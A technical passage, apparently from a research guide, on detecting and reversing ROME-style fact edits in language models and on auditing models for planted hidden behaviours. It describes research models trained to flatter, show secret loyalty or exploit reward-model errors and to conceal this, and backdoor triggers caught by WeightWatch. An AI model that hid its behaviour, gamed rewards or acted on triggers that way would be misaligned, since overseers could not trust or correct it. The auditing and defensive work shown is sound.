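For a similar reason, an edit can fail to carry over to prompts that describe the subject instead of naming it, as when the edit to the actress's mother tongue didn't carry over to a prompt about one of her films. The edit has no effect if the model identifies the subject only after the edited layer, or at a token whose key doesn't match.

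An edit usually carries over to other names for the subject. Cohen and colleagues found that this happened at least 86.8 per cent of the time in every setting, for aliases such as Prince Roger Nelson for the musician Prince. Presumably the layers below the edited one give the two names similar keys. In an informal test on GPT-2, however, changing where "cheese" comes from did not affect the French word "fromage", although it did affect some individual cheeses, such as cheddar. An investigator should test foreign names and narrower terms separately.

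### Consequences of the new fact

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy. Someone who learned of the move would update both facts, but a model may not. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure this, using facts within two steps of the edited one. In their main example, the edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The tests then include:

- logical consequences, such as whether Prince is now Carminowe's sibling
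- facts about the new answer, such as the professions of Prince's siblings
- questions that reach the subject indirectly, such as who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are.

The evaluation included only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts it needed. A wrong answer therefore means that the model didn't combine the new fact with what it knew.

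After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5 per cent of the questions about logical consequences and about 38 per cent of each of the other two kinds. Accuracy was lower for popular subjects. In GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Popular subjects have many connected facts, so editing one fact requires more changes elsewhere.

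Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA and found that the model kept its old answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. In 45 per cent it avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in the remaining 34.5 per cent it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. An investigator who searches the outputs only for "Italy" and "France" would therefore miss many of the answers that the edit changed.

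Results from 2026 are more favourable to editing. Mao and colleagues measured portability, which tests whether a model can reason with the new fact. ROME raised it from 22 to 58 per cent in Llama 3 8B, from 26 to 54 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 22 to 56 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, these scores are still far below the near-perfect success on the edited question itself. The two benchmarks use different questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the earlier results comes from the newer models.

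Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran RippleEdits with 100 edits of popular subjects on several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Between 18 and 99 of the edits passed the initial check, depending on the model and method, and the scores for consequences cover only those edits. A method that succeeds on only the 18 easiest edits could therefore look better than one that succeeds on nearly all 100. An investigator with a single edit would do better to list its consequences and test each one.

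### Edits that damage the whole model

Some edits change nearly every answer. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Afterwards the model couldn't write coherent text and did little better than guessing on three standard tasks.

A quick way to find such damage is to measure perplexity, and 50 ordinary sentences are enough. The usual test of similar subjects isn't reliable here, as two edits to GPT-2 XL show:

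| Edit | Similar subjects unaffected | Perplexity | Score on a two-choice reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, a product of Apple → Microsoft | Yes | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University, headquarters in Nashville → Toronto | No | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The first edit has a perfect locality score, although the model is close to useless. The second fails the locality test, but the model still works normally.

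*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) called these cases a fundamental limitation of ROME. It showed that such edits wreck a model even when they are the first edit made, and that they move the weights about a thousand times as far as normal edits do. But later in 2024, Gupta and colleagues and Yang and colleagues traced the damage to the mismatched keys in the public program, which the corrected version, r-ROME, avoids.

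The mismatch is so destructive because the factor in the reach formula is large for almost every key when the denominator is close to zero. In the earlier variation on the worked example, the denominator drops from 2 to 0.1, so the factor for $(1, 0, 0)$ rises from 0.25 to 5. That key receives five times the full value change instead of a quarter of it, and the same happens at tokens throughout any text.

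For the edits that wrecked GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity was 26,085 with the original program and 70.7 with the corrected one, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. The correction also worked in Llama 2 7B, where only 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact records cause harmful edits. Those edits had a different pattern, with subjects that end in a full stop, and nobody has explained it.

An investigator should check perplexity first, because if the edit has broken the model's general ability to predict text, every other test is meaningless. But normal perplexity is only weak evidence that the edit left other answers unchanged. Among 1,000 ordinary ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity was 74.3, and many of those edits would still have changed other answers about their subjects.

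### Stating the result as a prediction

A good first description of the edit is that the Eiffel Tower's name now makes "Rome" more likely in whatever follows, most strongly in statements about location. This is more accurate than saying that the model believes the tower is in Rome. If it did, it should give different answers to reversed questions, descriptions and questions about consequences, and mentioning the tower should not affect where it says Barack Obama was born, but the experiments mostly show the opposite.

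This description is also only partly right, because edits also carry over to most aliases and some consequences. The newest models in these tests date from 2024, and larger or more recent ones may better connect an edited fact to the rest of their knowledge. The investigator has to find out which description fits the edited model.

An investigator can write down predictions for prompts that played no part in finding the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investigator expects the edited model to answer 60 of 200 new prompts differently, and that 70 answers change, including 50 of the expected ones. Then 83 per cent of the predicted changes occurred, and the predictions covered 71 per cent of the actual changes. The 20 changes the investigator missed are worth examining. If most of those prompts mention Gustave Eiffel, for example, the edit probably affects answers about the engineer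 as well as the tower, and the investigator can revise the description of the edit and test it on another set of prompts.

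## How to undo an edit, and what success shows

An investigator who has the original weights can undo an edit exactly by copying the original matrix over the edited one, which is the same as subtracting $\Delta W$ from $W'$. The swap is also a test when the publisher has fine-tuned the rest of the model. If restoring only that matrix changes the model's answer from "Rome" back to "Paris", the new answer depended on the edited matrix.

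Without the original weights, the investigator has to estimate which part of $W'$ is the edit, or find another way to bring back the old answer.

### Removing the largest singular components

The simplest method, from Youssef and colleagues, is the removal step of their detection test, used as a repair. It deletes the $k$ largest pieces of $W'$:

$$W'_{(k)} = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

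It requires no training and no information about the fact, but the investigator has to know which matrix to repair.

The method relies on the edit being large compared with the pieces of the original matrix. A ROME update has a single nonzero singular value,

$$\frac{\|r_*\|\,\|C^{-1}k_*\|}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

which grows with the value change $r_*$. ROME's search often produces a large value change because it demands such a high probability for the new answer. In the worked example the update has size 2.24, while both pieces of $W$ have size 1. The earlier toy matrix with pieces of size 20 and 4 shows the opposite case. There the edit is the smaller piece, so deleting the largest one would remove the original matrix and leave only the edit.

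Even a large edit doesn't come out cleanly. In the worked example, $W'$ has pieces of size 3.18 and 0.94. The column of the larger piece has a cosine of 0.99 with the update's column, but deleting that piece gives

$$W'_{(1)} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & -0.33 & 0\\ -0.10 & 0.04 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps the subject's key to $(1.43, -0.16)$. The edited matrix gave $(2, 5)$ and the original gave $(2, 1)$, so the edit is gone, but the original output hasn't returned because the deleted piece also contained part of the original matrix. Deleting one piece does much less damage in a real matrix, which has 1,600 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, but it still removes part of the original.

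The largest piece matches the update's column almost exactly in GPT-2 XL and less closely in GPT-J. In Llama 3, its average cosine with that column is only 0.20. The next three pieces average 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages, so the edit's position among the pieces seems to vary from fact to fact. So we should expect deleting one piece to be enough to undo the edit in GPT-2 XL but not in Llama 3.

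Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 successful ROME edits, ten for each of 31 CounterFact relations. They counted how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's, and how often the repaired model still gave the new answer. The table shows the two percentages in that order.

| Pieces removed | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 0.6 / 100 |
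| 1 | 87.1 / 7.4 | 32.3 / 60.6 | 5.5 / 95.5 | 31.9 / 62.9 |
| 2 | 88.4 / 4.8 | 72.9 / 6.8 | 28.4 / 66.5 | 51.9 / 42.6 |
| 5 | 91.3 / 1.9 | 77.4 / 3.2 | 66.8 / 20.3 | 56.8 / 34.2 |
| 10 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 78.1 / 2.6 | 76.8 / 9.0 | 62.9 / 27.4 |
| 15 | 93.9 / 1.0 | 78.7 / 2.3 | 80.0 / 6.5 | 62.6 / 24.5 |

The best recovery was 94.5 per cent in GPT-2 XL (with 11 pieces removed), 80.0 per cent in both GPT-J (14) and Llama 3 (15), and 62.9 per cent in Qwen2.5. Youssef and colleagues chose these numbers of pieces by looking at the test results, which an investigator can't do. The choice hardly matters for ROME, because always removing 15 pieces would have lowered recovery by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of the four models. Recovery in Llama 3 was highest at 15 pieces, the largest number tested, so removing more might have helped.

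The edit disappears more often than the original output returns. With 15 pieces removed, about 19 per cent of the GPT-J prompts led to neither the edited answer nor the original one. In GPT-2 XL, for example, one edit put National Highway 45 in Venezuela. The original model continued the prompt with "Georgia", but the repaired model continued it with "Mexico". Some failures are less serious than they look, because calling David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player" also counts as a failure. In Qwen2.5, though, many edits survived. For example, the repaired model still named Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

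The repair also brings the full next-token probabilities closer to the original ones. With 15 pieces removed, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model fell from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL, from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3, and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5. These measurements use the prompts about the edited facts, so they don't show whether the model's other answers are back to normal.

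To test general abilities, Youssef and colleagues compared edited and repaired copies of Llama 3 on six standard tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The repaired copies did about as well as the edited ones and varied less. This comparison shows that the repair did no further harm, but it can't show whether the repaired copies match the original model.

### Other editing methods and larger batches

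The right number of pieces to remove depends heavily on the editing method. This table gives the best recovery in each setting and the number of pieces removed from each altered matrix.

| Method and model | Facts edited | Original output recovered | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74% | 1 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 1 | 71% | 1 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 1 | 75% | 54 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 55% | 33 |
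| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 64% | 2,162 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1,000 | 59% | 105 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 67% | 490 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 47% | 1,065 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | 81% | 550 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 63% | 1,065 |

The number of pieces removed matters a great deal. Removing a second piece after a MEND edit to GPT-J cuts recovery from 71 to 11 per cent. For a single AlphaEdit edit to Llama 3, the best setting removes more than half of each altered matrix's pieces. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edit less prominent. Surprisingly, a model that loses so much of five matrices still returns its original next token 64 per cent of the time. The capability tests covered only ROME edits with 15 pieces removed, so it is unclear what else such a model loses.

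Larger batches made little difference to recovery after AlphaEdit edits but lowered it after MEMIT edits. Results for 1,000 facts edited in ten successive batches were similar to those for a single batch.

An investigator could choose how many pieces to remove by making practice edits in a related public model, or by removing pieces until a suspected new answer disappears. The second approach is risky because the new answer usually disappears before the old one fully returns.

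### One mask for many edits

Singular-component removal repairs each edited matrix separately. *One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether a single repair can work for many edits. The repair is a mask $M$, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as $W'$. The entry-by-entry product $W' \odot M$ keeps the weights where $M$ is one and sets the others to zero.

The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact facts, each edited with ROME in a separate copy of the model. For each example, the program inserts the edited matrix, applies the shared mask and adjusts the mask to reduce

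$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\!\big(0,\; 3 - [\log P(o) - \log P(o')]\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the original model. The second penalises the mask if $s$, the share of weights it zeroes, exceeds a tenth. The third pushes the old answer $o$ to be at least about 20 times as probable as the new answer $o'$. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts at once and trained the mask on one of the altered layers.

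These are the results for facts that played no part in training the mask:

| Method and model | Weights set to zero | Prefers old answer to new | Same top token as original | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
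| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts. On ten other relations, the ROME mask made the model prefer the old answer 77 per cent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama 3.2. Both rates are clearly lower than on the test facts, especially in Llama 3.2, but a mask that had only learned the answers to its training facts should have done much worse.

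So edits about different facts seem to depend on some of the same weights. The paper's explanation is "overattention", in which the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, attention in later layers picks it up, and it outweighs the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's direct contribution to the answer's score was 35 times the normal level, followed by spikes in later attention. The mask removed those spikes and left the later MLPs largely unchanged.

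In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the masked weights by only a tenth as much, on average, as it changed weights across the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't work by cancelling the update entry by entry. The zeroed weights are concentrated in a few entries of the layer's output, one of which loses 75 per cent of its weights. This fits the idea of a shared route through the model, but it also means that the mask removes original weights along with the edit.

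The researchers also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, which cut the success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the shared mechanism is necessary for edits to succeed. "Important" would be a safer word, since more than a third of the edits still worked. Repeating the experiment with a random mask of the same size and pattern would show how much of the drop comes from these particular weights and how much from damaging the layer.

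The main obstacle for an investigator is that training the mask requires the original model's outputs. Someone who has those can usually restore the original matrix instead. The mask could still help if someone fine-tuned the model after the edit, but the published tests don't cover this.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A model may contain both a planted falsehood and corrections that its users want to keep. Removing the largest singular components would damage both. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a more precise method that adjusts individual entries of the largest singular vectors.

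Each vector $u_i$ or $v_i$ gets a gate with the same number of entries, each between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the vector by its gate, entry by entry, and then rescales the result to the vector's original norm. Training adjusts the gates so that, on the selected facts, the model behaves like a version with the largest pieces removed entirely. That version stands in for the missing original model. A penalty discourages changes at any token other than the subject's last one.

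The researchers used ROME to edit 100 CounterFact facts in one model, then reversed 50 of the edits. The first result column shows how often the model then predicted the original model's next token for the reversed edits. The other two columns show how often it still predicted the edited model's next token for the remaining edits.

| Model | Reversed facts match original | Remaining edits kept | Remaining edits kept if the largest pieces are removed |
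|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 74% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 90% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 84% | 31% |

The method clearly separates the two groups of facts, although the edited models already matched the original on 21 to 31 per cent of the facts to be reversed. The tests use reworded prompts, which don't always trigger an edit.

Reversing one fact disturbs the others less than reversing many. In GPT-2 XL, the average divergence from the edited model on the remaining facts was 0.06 after reversing one fact and 0.50 after reversing 50. Edits that span several layers are harder to separate. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, reversing half of the facts recovered 59 per cent of their original outputs and kept 55 per cent of the other edits.

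A simpler alternative is to use AlphaEdit to edit the unwanted facts back. On CounterFact, this kept more of the remaining ROME edits than the gates did in all three models (85 per cent compared with 74 in GPT-2 XL, for example), but it reversed fewer of the selected facts in GPT-2 XL and Mistral. On zsRE, it kept fewer of the remaining edits, with 47 per cent in GPT-2 XL compared with 77 for the gates.

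Training on one wording could in principle hide an edit only for that wording, so the researchers also tested the prompts the editor had used. In Mistral, the divergence from the original model on these prompts fell from 7.2 to 1.4, so the repair also worked on them, though imperfectly.

The gates don't require the original weights, but the investigator has to supply the subject and relation of every fact to be reversed. If the investigator names the wrong facts, the method will alter answers that were never edited. The paper does not test the effect of such detection errors.

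### Bringing back the old answer through the prompt

MEMENTO, a method Baser and colleagues use in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, can also recover the old answer without changing the weights. It places 16 learned vectors in front of every question. Three terms in the training objective favor vectors that raise the old answer's probability, rank it above the new one and match the original model's prediction. A fourth term discourages changes to unrelated text.

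They trained one such prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They covered five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. The prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80.07 per cent of the test facts on average, with results ranging from 72 to 86 per cent. A prefix trained on one method's edits also worked on edits made by the other methods, with average recovery between 74 and 83 per cent.

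The prefix can weaken the edit because it changes the key $k$ at the subject's last token, which changes the edit's contribution $\Delta W\,k$. Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced this contribution by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3. The reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough by itself to recover a fact.

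Ordinary users can't insert vectors into a hosted model, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix of 16 real tokens. This recovered 43 to 56 per cent of the original predictions, with an average of 49. The prefix works through a text interface, but finding it requires access to the model's gradients and a set of known edits.

The prefix also affects unedited models. On average, it raised the share of factual questions they answered correctly from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent, as judged by another language model. The prefix may therefore help models state facts in general, and an answer that changes when the prefix is added is not evidence of an edit.

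This result is also hard to reconcile with the recovery figures. In unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of continuations that begin with the correct answer from 29 to 72 per cent. An edited model with the same prefix matches the original's top prediction 84 per cent of the time, which is puzzling if the prefix changes so many first words in the original model. The two experiments may have used different prompts, or the original model may have received the prefix in both. The 80 per cent figure deserves some caution until this is clear.

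### Are edits hard to reverse?

An edit to the weights can persist through ordinary use and still be easy to remove for someone who works on the right matrix. Mao and colleagues describe such edits as precise and persistent, in contrast to edits that work through the prompt or an external memory. Their benchmark measures whether an edit succeeds, how it affects reasoning and what side effects it has. Recovery rates of 80 per cent or more come from a different setting, which explains much of the apparent conflict with their description.

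The repair methods also differ in what they take from the original model:

| Method | Taken from the original model | Other knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the largest pieces | Nothing | The altered matrices and how many pieces to remove |
| Shared mask | Old answers and outputs for the training edits | The altered matrix |
| Gated singular vectors | Nothing | The altered matrices and the facts to reverse |
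| Learned prefix | Old answers and outputs for the training edits | A prompt about the fact |

Two of the four methods need the original model during training but not afterwards. Of the methods that never use it, removing the largest pieces requires the fewest assumptions. It works very well for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL but much less well for Qwen2.5 or for AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3. An investigator with an unfamiliar recent model and an unknown editing method would have good reason to call the edit hard to reverse.

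### Does the old fact survive?

The shared-mask paper concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. This is plausible because both methods leave most layers unchanged.

The experiments support this, but less directly than the recovery percentages suggest. Many of the original outputs aren't facts. Given a prompt about whom Linate Airport was named after, GPT-2 XL continues with "the plane was reported missing", and a repaired model counts as a success if its output also begins with "the". The mask results are better evidence because they come from comparing the old and new answers directly. But the mask and the prefix are both trained on old answers, so some of their success may come from what training added. Removing singular components involves no training, so its success must come from what the edited model already contains.

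A related test supplies the first token of the original model's output and lets the edited model continue. In the CounterFact tests on Llama 3, the model never produced that token on its own after a ROME edit, but when given it, 54 per cent of the tokens that followed matched the original's. This is only weak evidence that the fact survived the edit, because the first token may already reveal the answer.

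A successful repair shows that the model could still reach the old answer and that the new answer depended on the part the investigator changed. It doesn't show where the old fact is stored. In the worked example, removing the largest piece leaves an output quite unlike the original, yet a real model could still answer "Paris" if other layers supply it. The conclusion that the new answer depended on the changed part also needs a control, because damaging an unedited layer can change an answer too. The investigator should apply the same removal to neighbouring layers and check that the model still answers "Rome".

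An investigator could also repair the model without learning which fact was edited. For example, they could delete 15 pieces, restore "Paris" and still not know that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower. But the repaired model can serve as a rough substitute for the original. The investigator could ask the edited and repaired models the same questions and look for answers that differ, although some would differ because the repair damaged the model.

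In GPT-2 XL, the removed piece may be informative, because its column nearly matches the update's. Finding the subject requires the row, which Youssef and colleagues didn't compare. In the worked example, the row also matches, with a cosine of 0.99. If that also holds in real models, an investigator could multiply the row by $C$ and search for the subject without the original weights.

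## What to do when the change is not a single edited fact

If an investigator subtracts the original weights and finds a difference in every layer instead of one rank-one matrix, the publisher has probably trained the model further. That training may have taught the model a habit, such as flattering its users, or planted a trigger that switches on hidden behaviour. Restoring the original weights still removes the change, but finding out what the change does is much harder without ROME's formula.

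### What the investigator loses without the formula

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to train a model further. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for each matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is the update, $\Delta W = BA$. If $B$ has only one column, the update is a column times a row, as in ROME, but the row does not come from a subject's key in any known way.

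Ordinary gradient descent shows why. Suppose the key $k_t$ enters a matrix at token $t$ of the training text, and $g_t$ is the direction in which moving the output would lower the loss fastest. With a fixed step size $\eta$, training the whole matrix produces

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_t g_t\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over all the tokens in the training text, often millions, so each row of the update mixes many keys. The keys also appear without the factor $C^{-1}$, so multiplying by the key covariance $C$ no longer cancels anything.

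In the worked example with three-entry keys, suppose training uses two tokens with the keys $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ and moves the output in the same direction for both. The update has rank one, and its row is $(3, 1, 1)$. An investigator who mistakes it for a ROME edit multiplies the row by $C$ and gets $(12, 1, 1)$. This has a cosine of 0.99 with the candidate key $(1, 0, 0)$, which was not used in training, but only 0.93 with $(2, 1, 0)$, one of the two keys that were. Using KSTER to search for the subject would therefore return a wrong name with a nearly perfect score.

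LoRA adds further complications. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$, and some of this randomness remains in the rows of $A$ at the end. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) also points out that infinitely many pairs of factors give the same update, because $BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $G$. The paper uses the singular value decomposition to give all these pairs one standard form. This makes updates comparable, but the decomposition always produces pieces at right angles to one another, and the behaviours a model learns needn't be arranged that way.

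A row learned in training can still correspond to something recognisable. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) shows that some directions in a LoRA trained for reasoning respond to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics, and to the position numbers in the names of molecules. These examples are hand-picked, and an investigator would not have put any of them on a list of subject names.

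When an update alters several layers, as with MEMIT, only the lowest altered matrix still receives the same keys as in the original model. A habit like flattery also has no subject or new answer to look for. The three main methods below therefore run a model that contains the update and study the resulting text or hidden states. A newer approach, described after them, trains a separate model to read the weights directly.

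### Keeping only the largest piece of each difference

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from 2026, introduces a method called SVD rank truncation. For every altered matrix, the investigator computes the difference from the original, keeps only its largest singular piece and adds that piece back to the original matrix:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

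The investigator then asks the resulting model about itself. The aim is to keep the new behaviour but remove any training that taught the model to conceal it. When undoing an edit, by contrast, the investigator deletes the largest pieces of the edited matrix to remove the behaviour itself.

The researchers tested the method on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models built for this kind of experiment. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which it had supposedly appeared. The other half learned it from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them showing the behaviour and half ordinary. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues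 also trained each one, in one of two ways, not to admit it. The 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of concealing them give 56 models.

For the truncation test, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as one asking it to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts.

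One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Before truncation, it answered that it sometimes hedges more than necessary. Afterwards, it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. The second answer is close to the truth but doesn't mention Anthropic, so an investigator would still have to try different affiliations and compare the answers.

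Truncation has a high success rate on document-trained models, but its advantage over tools that work without any weights looks modest for a method that needs the original model's weights. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the best such tool had the model continue many fragments of plain text outside the chat format. It found the behaviour of document-trained models 86.6 or 82.6 per cent of the time, depending on the concealment training. The figures aren't directly comparable with truncation's, because their investigator was a different language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that could hold longer conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a method that amplifies the differences between two models' next-token scores. This method performs about as well as truncation and can use a safety-prompted reference in place of the original model.

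### Why truncation might work

The researchers noticed that most of the weight differences in the AuditBench models have one large singular piece. They measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, which was mostly between 1 and 2. They hypothesize that the largest piece holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it. They say this is unverified and that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to separate the two.

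A small example shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose the behaviour contributes the first of these matrices to the difference and the concealment contributes the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Keeping the largest piece leaves exactly the behaviour. If the concealment had size 5 instead of 3, truncation would keep the concealment and delete the behaviour. And if both respond to the same inputs, the sum is

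$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which already has rank one, so truncation changes nothing. The stable rank can't tell a favourable case from an unfavourable one. It is 1.56 in the first example, where truncation works, and 1.64 when the concealment has size 5, where it fails.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the models may favour the method. They trained the concealment as a second LoRA while keeping the first one frozen, then added the two together. If a publisher taught a model to behave badly and to hide it in a single round of training, the two changes might be harder to separate. But the concealment training also included examples of the behaviour, so even in AuditBench the second LoRA isn't pure concealment. Someone with both LoRAs could test the hypothesis by checking whether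 the largest piece of the sum looks more like the first or the second.

Truncation can at best return the model to its state before the concealment training. At that stage, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time and the transcript-trained ones only 10.5 per cent. This probably explains much of the gap in the results. Documents that describe a behaviour give the model words for it, but a model trained on transcripts, which only show the behaviour, may learn it without being able to describe it. The transcript-trained models' differences are also less concentrated in a single piece.

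### A model with many hidden behaviours

All the AuditBench models have exactly one hidden behaviour, which suits a method that keeps one piece. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a harder case, a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, which are the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic invented 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It taught the model about all of them, trained it to exploit some, and trained it never to admit why. The model also exploited errors it had not practised exploiting, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim as well as habits.

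The researchers tried truncation on a version of this model, again with ten guesses:

| Pieces kept in each matrix | Behaviours identified, out of 52 | Answers that mention reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

With three pieces, the investigating program also began to suggest reward models as the cause. This was a brief experiment on one model with tiny counts, but rank one failed, as we would expect if many behaviours are spread over several pieces. The differences in this model also have a much higher stable rank than those in AuditBench. An investigator should therefore look at the singular values first and try several ranks, though the right rank is hard to choose without knowing how many behaviours there are.

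### Raising an alarm when the change is in use

An investigator can also wait for the behaviour to occur and try to recognise it from the model's hidden states. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this with a program called WeightWatch, which computes the difference for two matrices in every layer, the output matrix of attention and the second matrix of the MLP. It keeps the 20 largest singular pieces of each difference. From each piece it takes the column $u_i$, the direction in which that piece moves the hidden state, giving 40 directions per layer.

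While the model processes ordinary conversations, the program computes the cosine between each token's hidden state and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a cosine in a new conversation falls outside its direction's range, the program flags the conversation and widens the range. Suppose the direction is $(1, 0)$ and the cosine usually stays below 0.7. A normal hidden state of $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.60. If a trigger makes the altered layer add $(4, 0)$, the state becomes $(7, 4)$, the cosine rises to 0.87 and the program flags the conversation.

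The program needs no examples of the planted behaviour, and its false alarm rate falls as it processes more text. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$-th one sets a new maximum for a given direction is $1/n$, and the same holds for a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent only after 256,000 conversations. Far fewer may be enough, because one unusual conversation probably falls outside the ranges for several directions at once.

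Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and models that had undergone unlearning. The table shows some of the results, including the two weakest.

| Model | Relevant completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, one trigger | 100% | 0.36% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, several triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
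| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous knowledge | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the method flags 93 to 100 per cent of backdoor uses, but the second row falls well below that. They think this is because the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. This is a weakness of the method, since the program treats a trigger's effect as normal once the trigger has appeared in the text that sets the normal ranges. The range also widens after an alarm, so a second use of the trigger may go unnoticed. An investigator therefore has to keep the first alarm and read the conversation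 that caused it.

With false alarms limited to 2 per cent, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent of the triggered prompts on each of the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning. At the same limit, BEAT, a detector that needs only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent.

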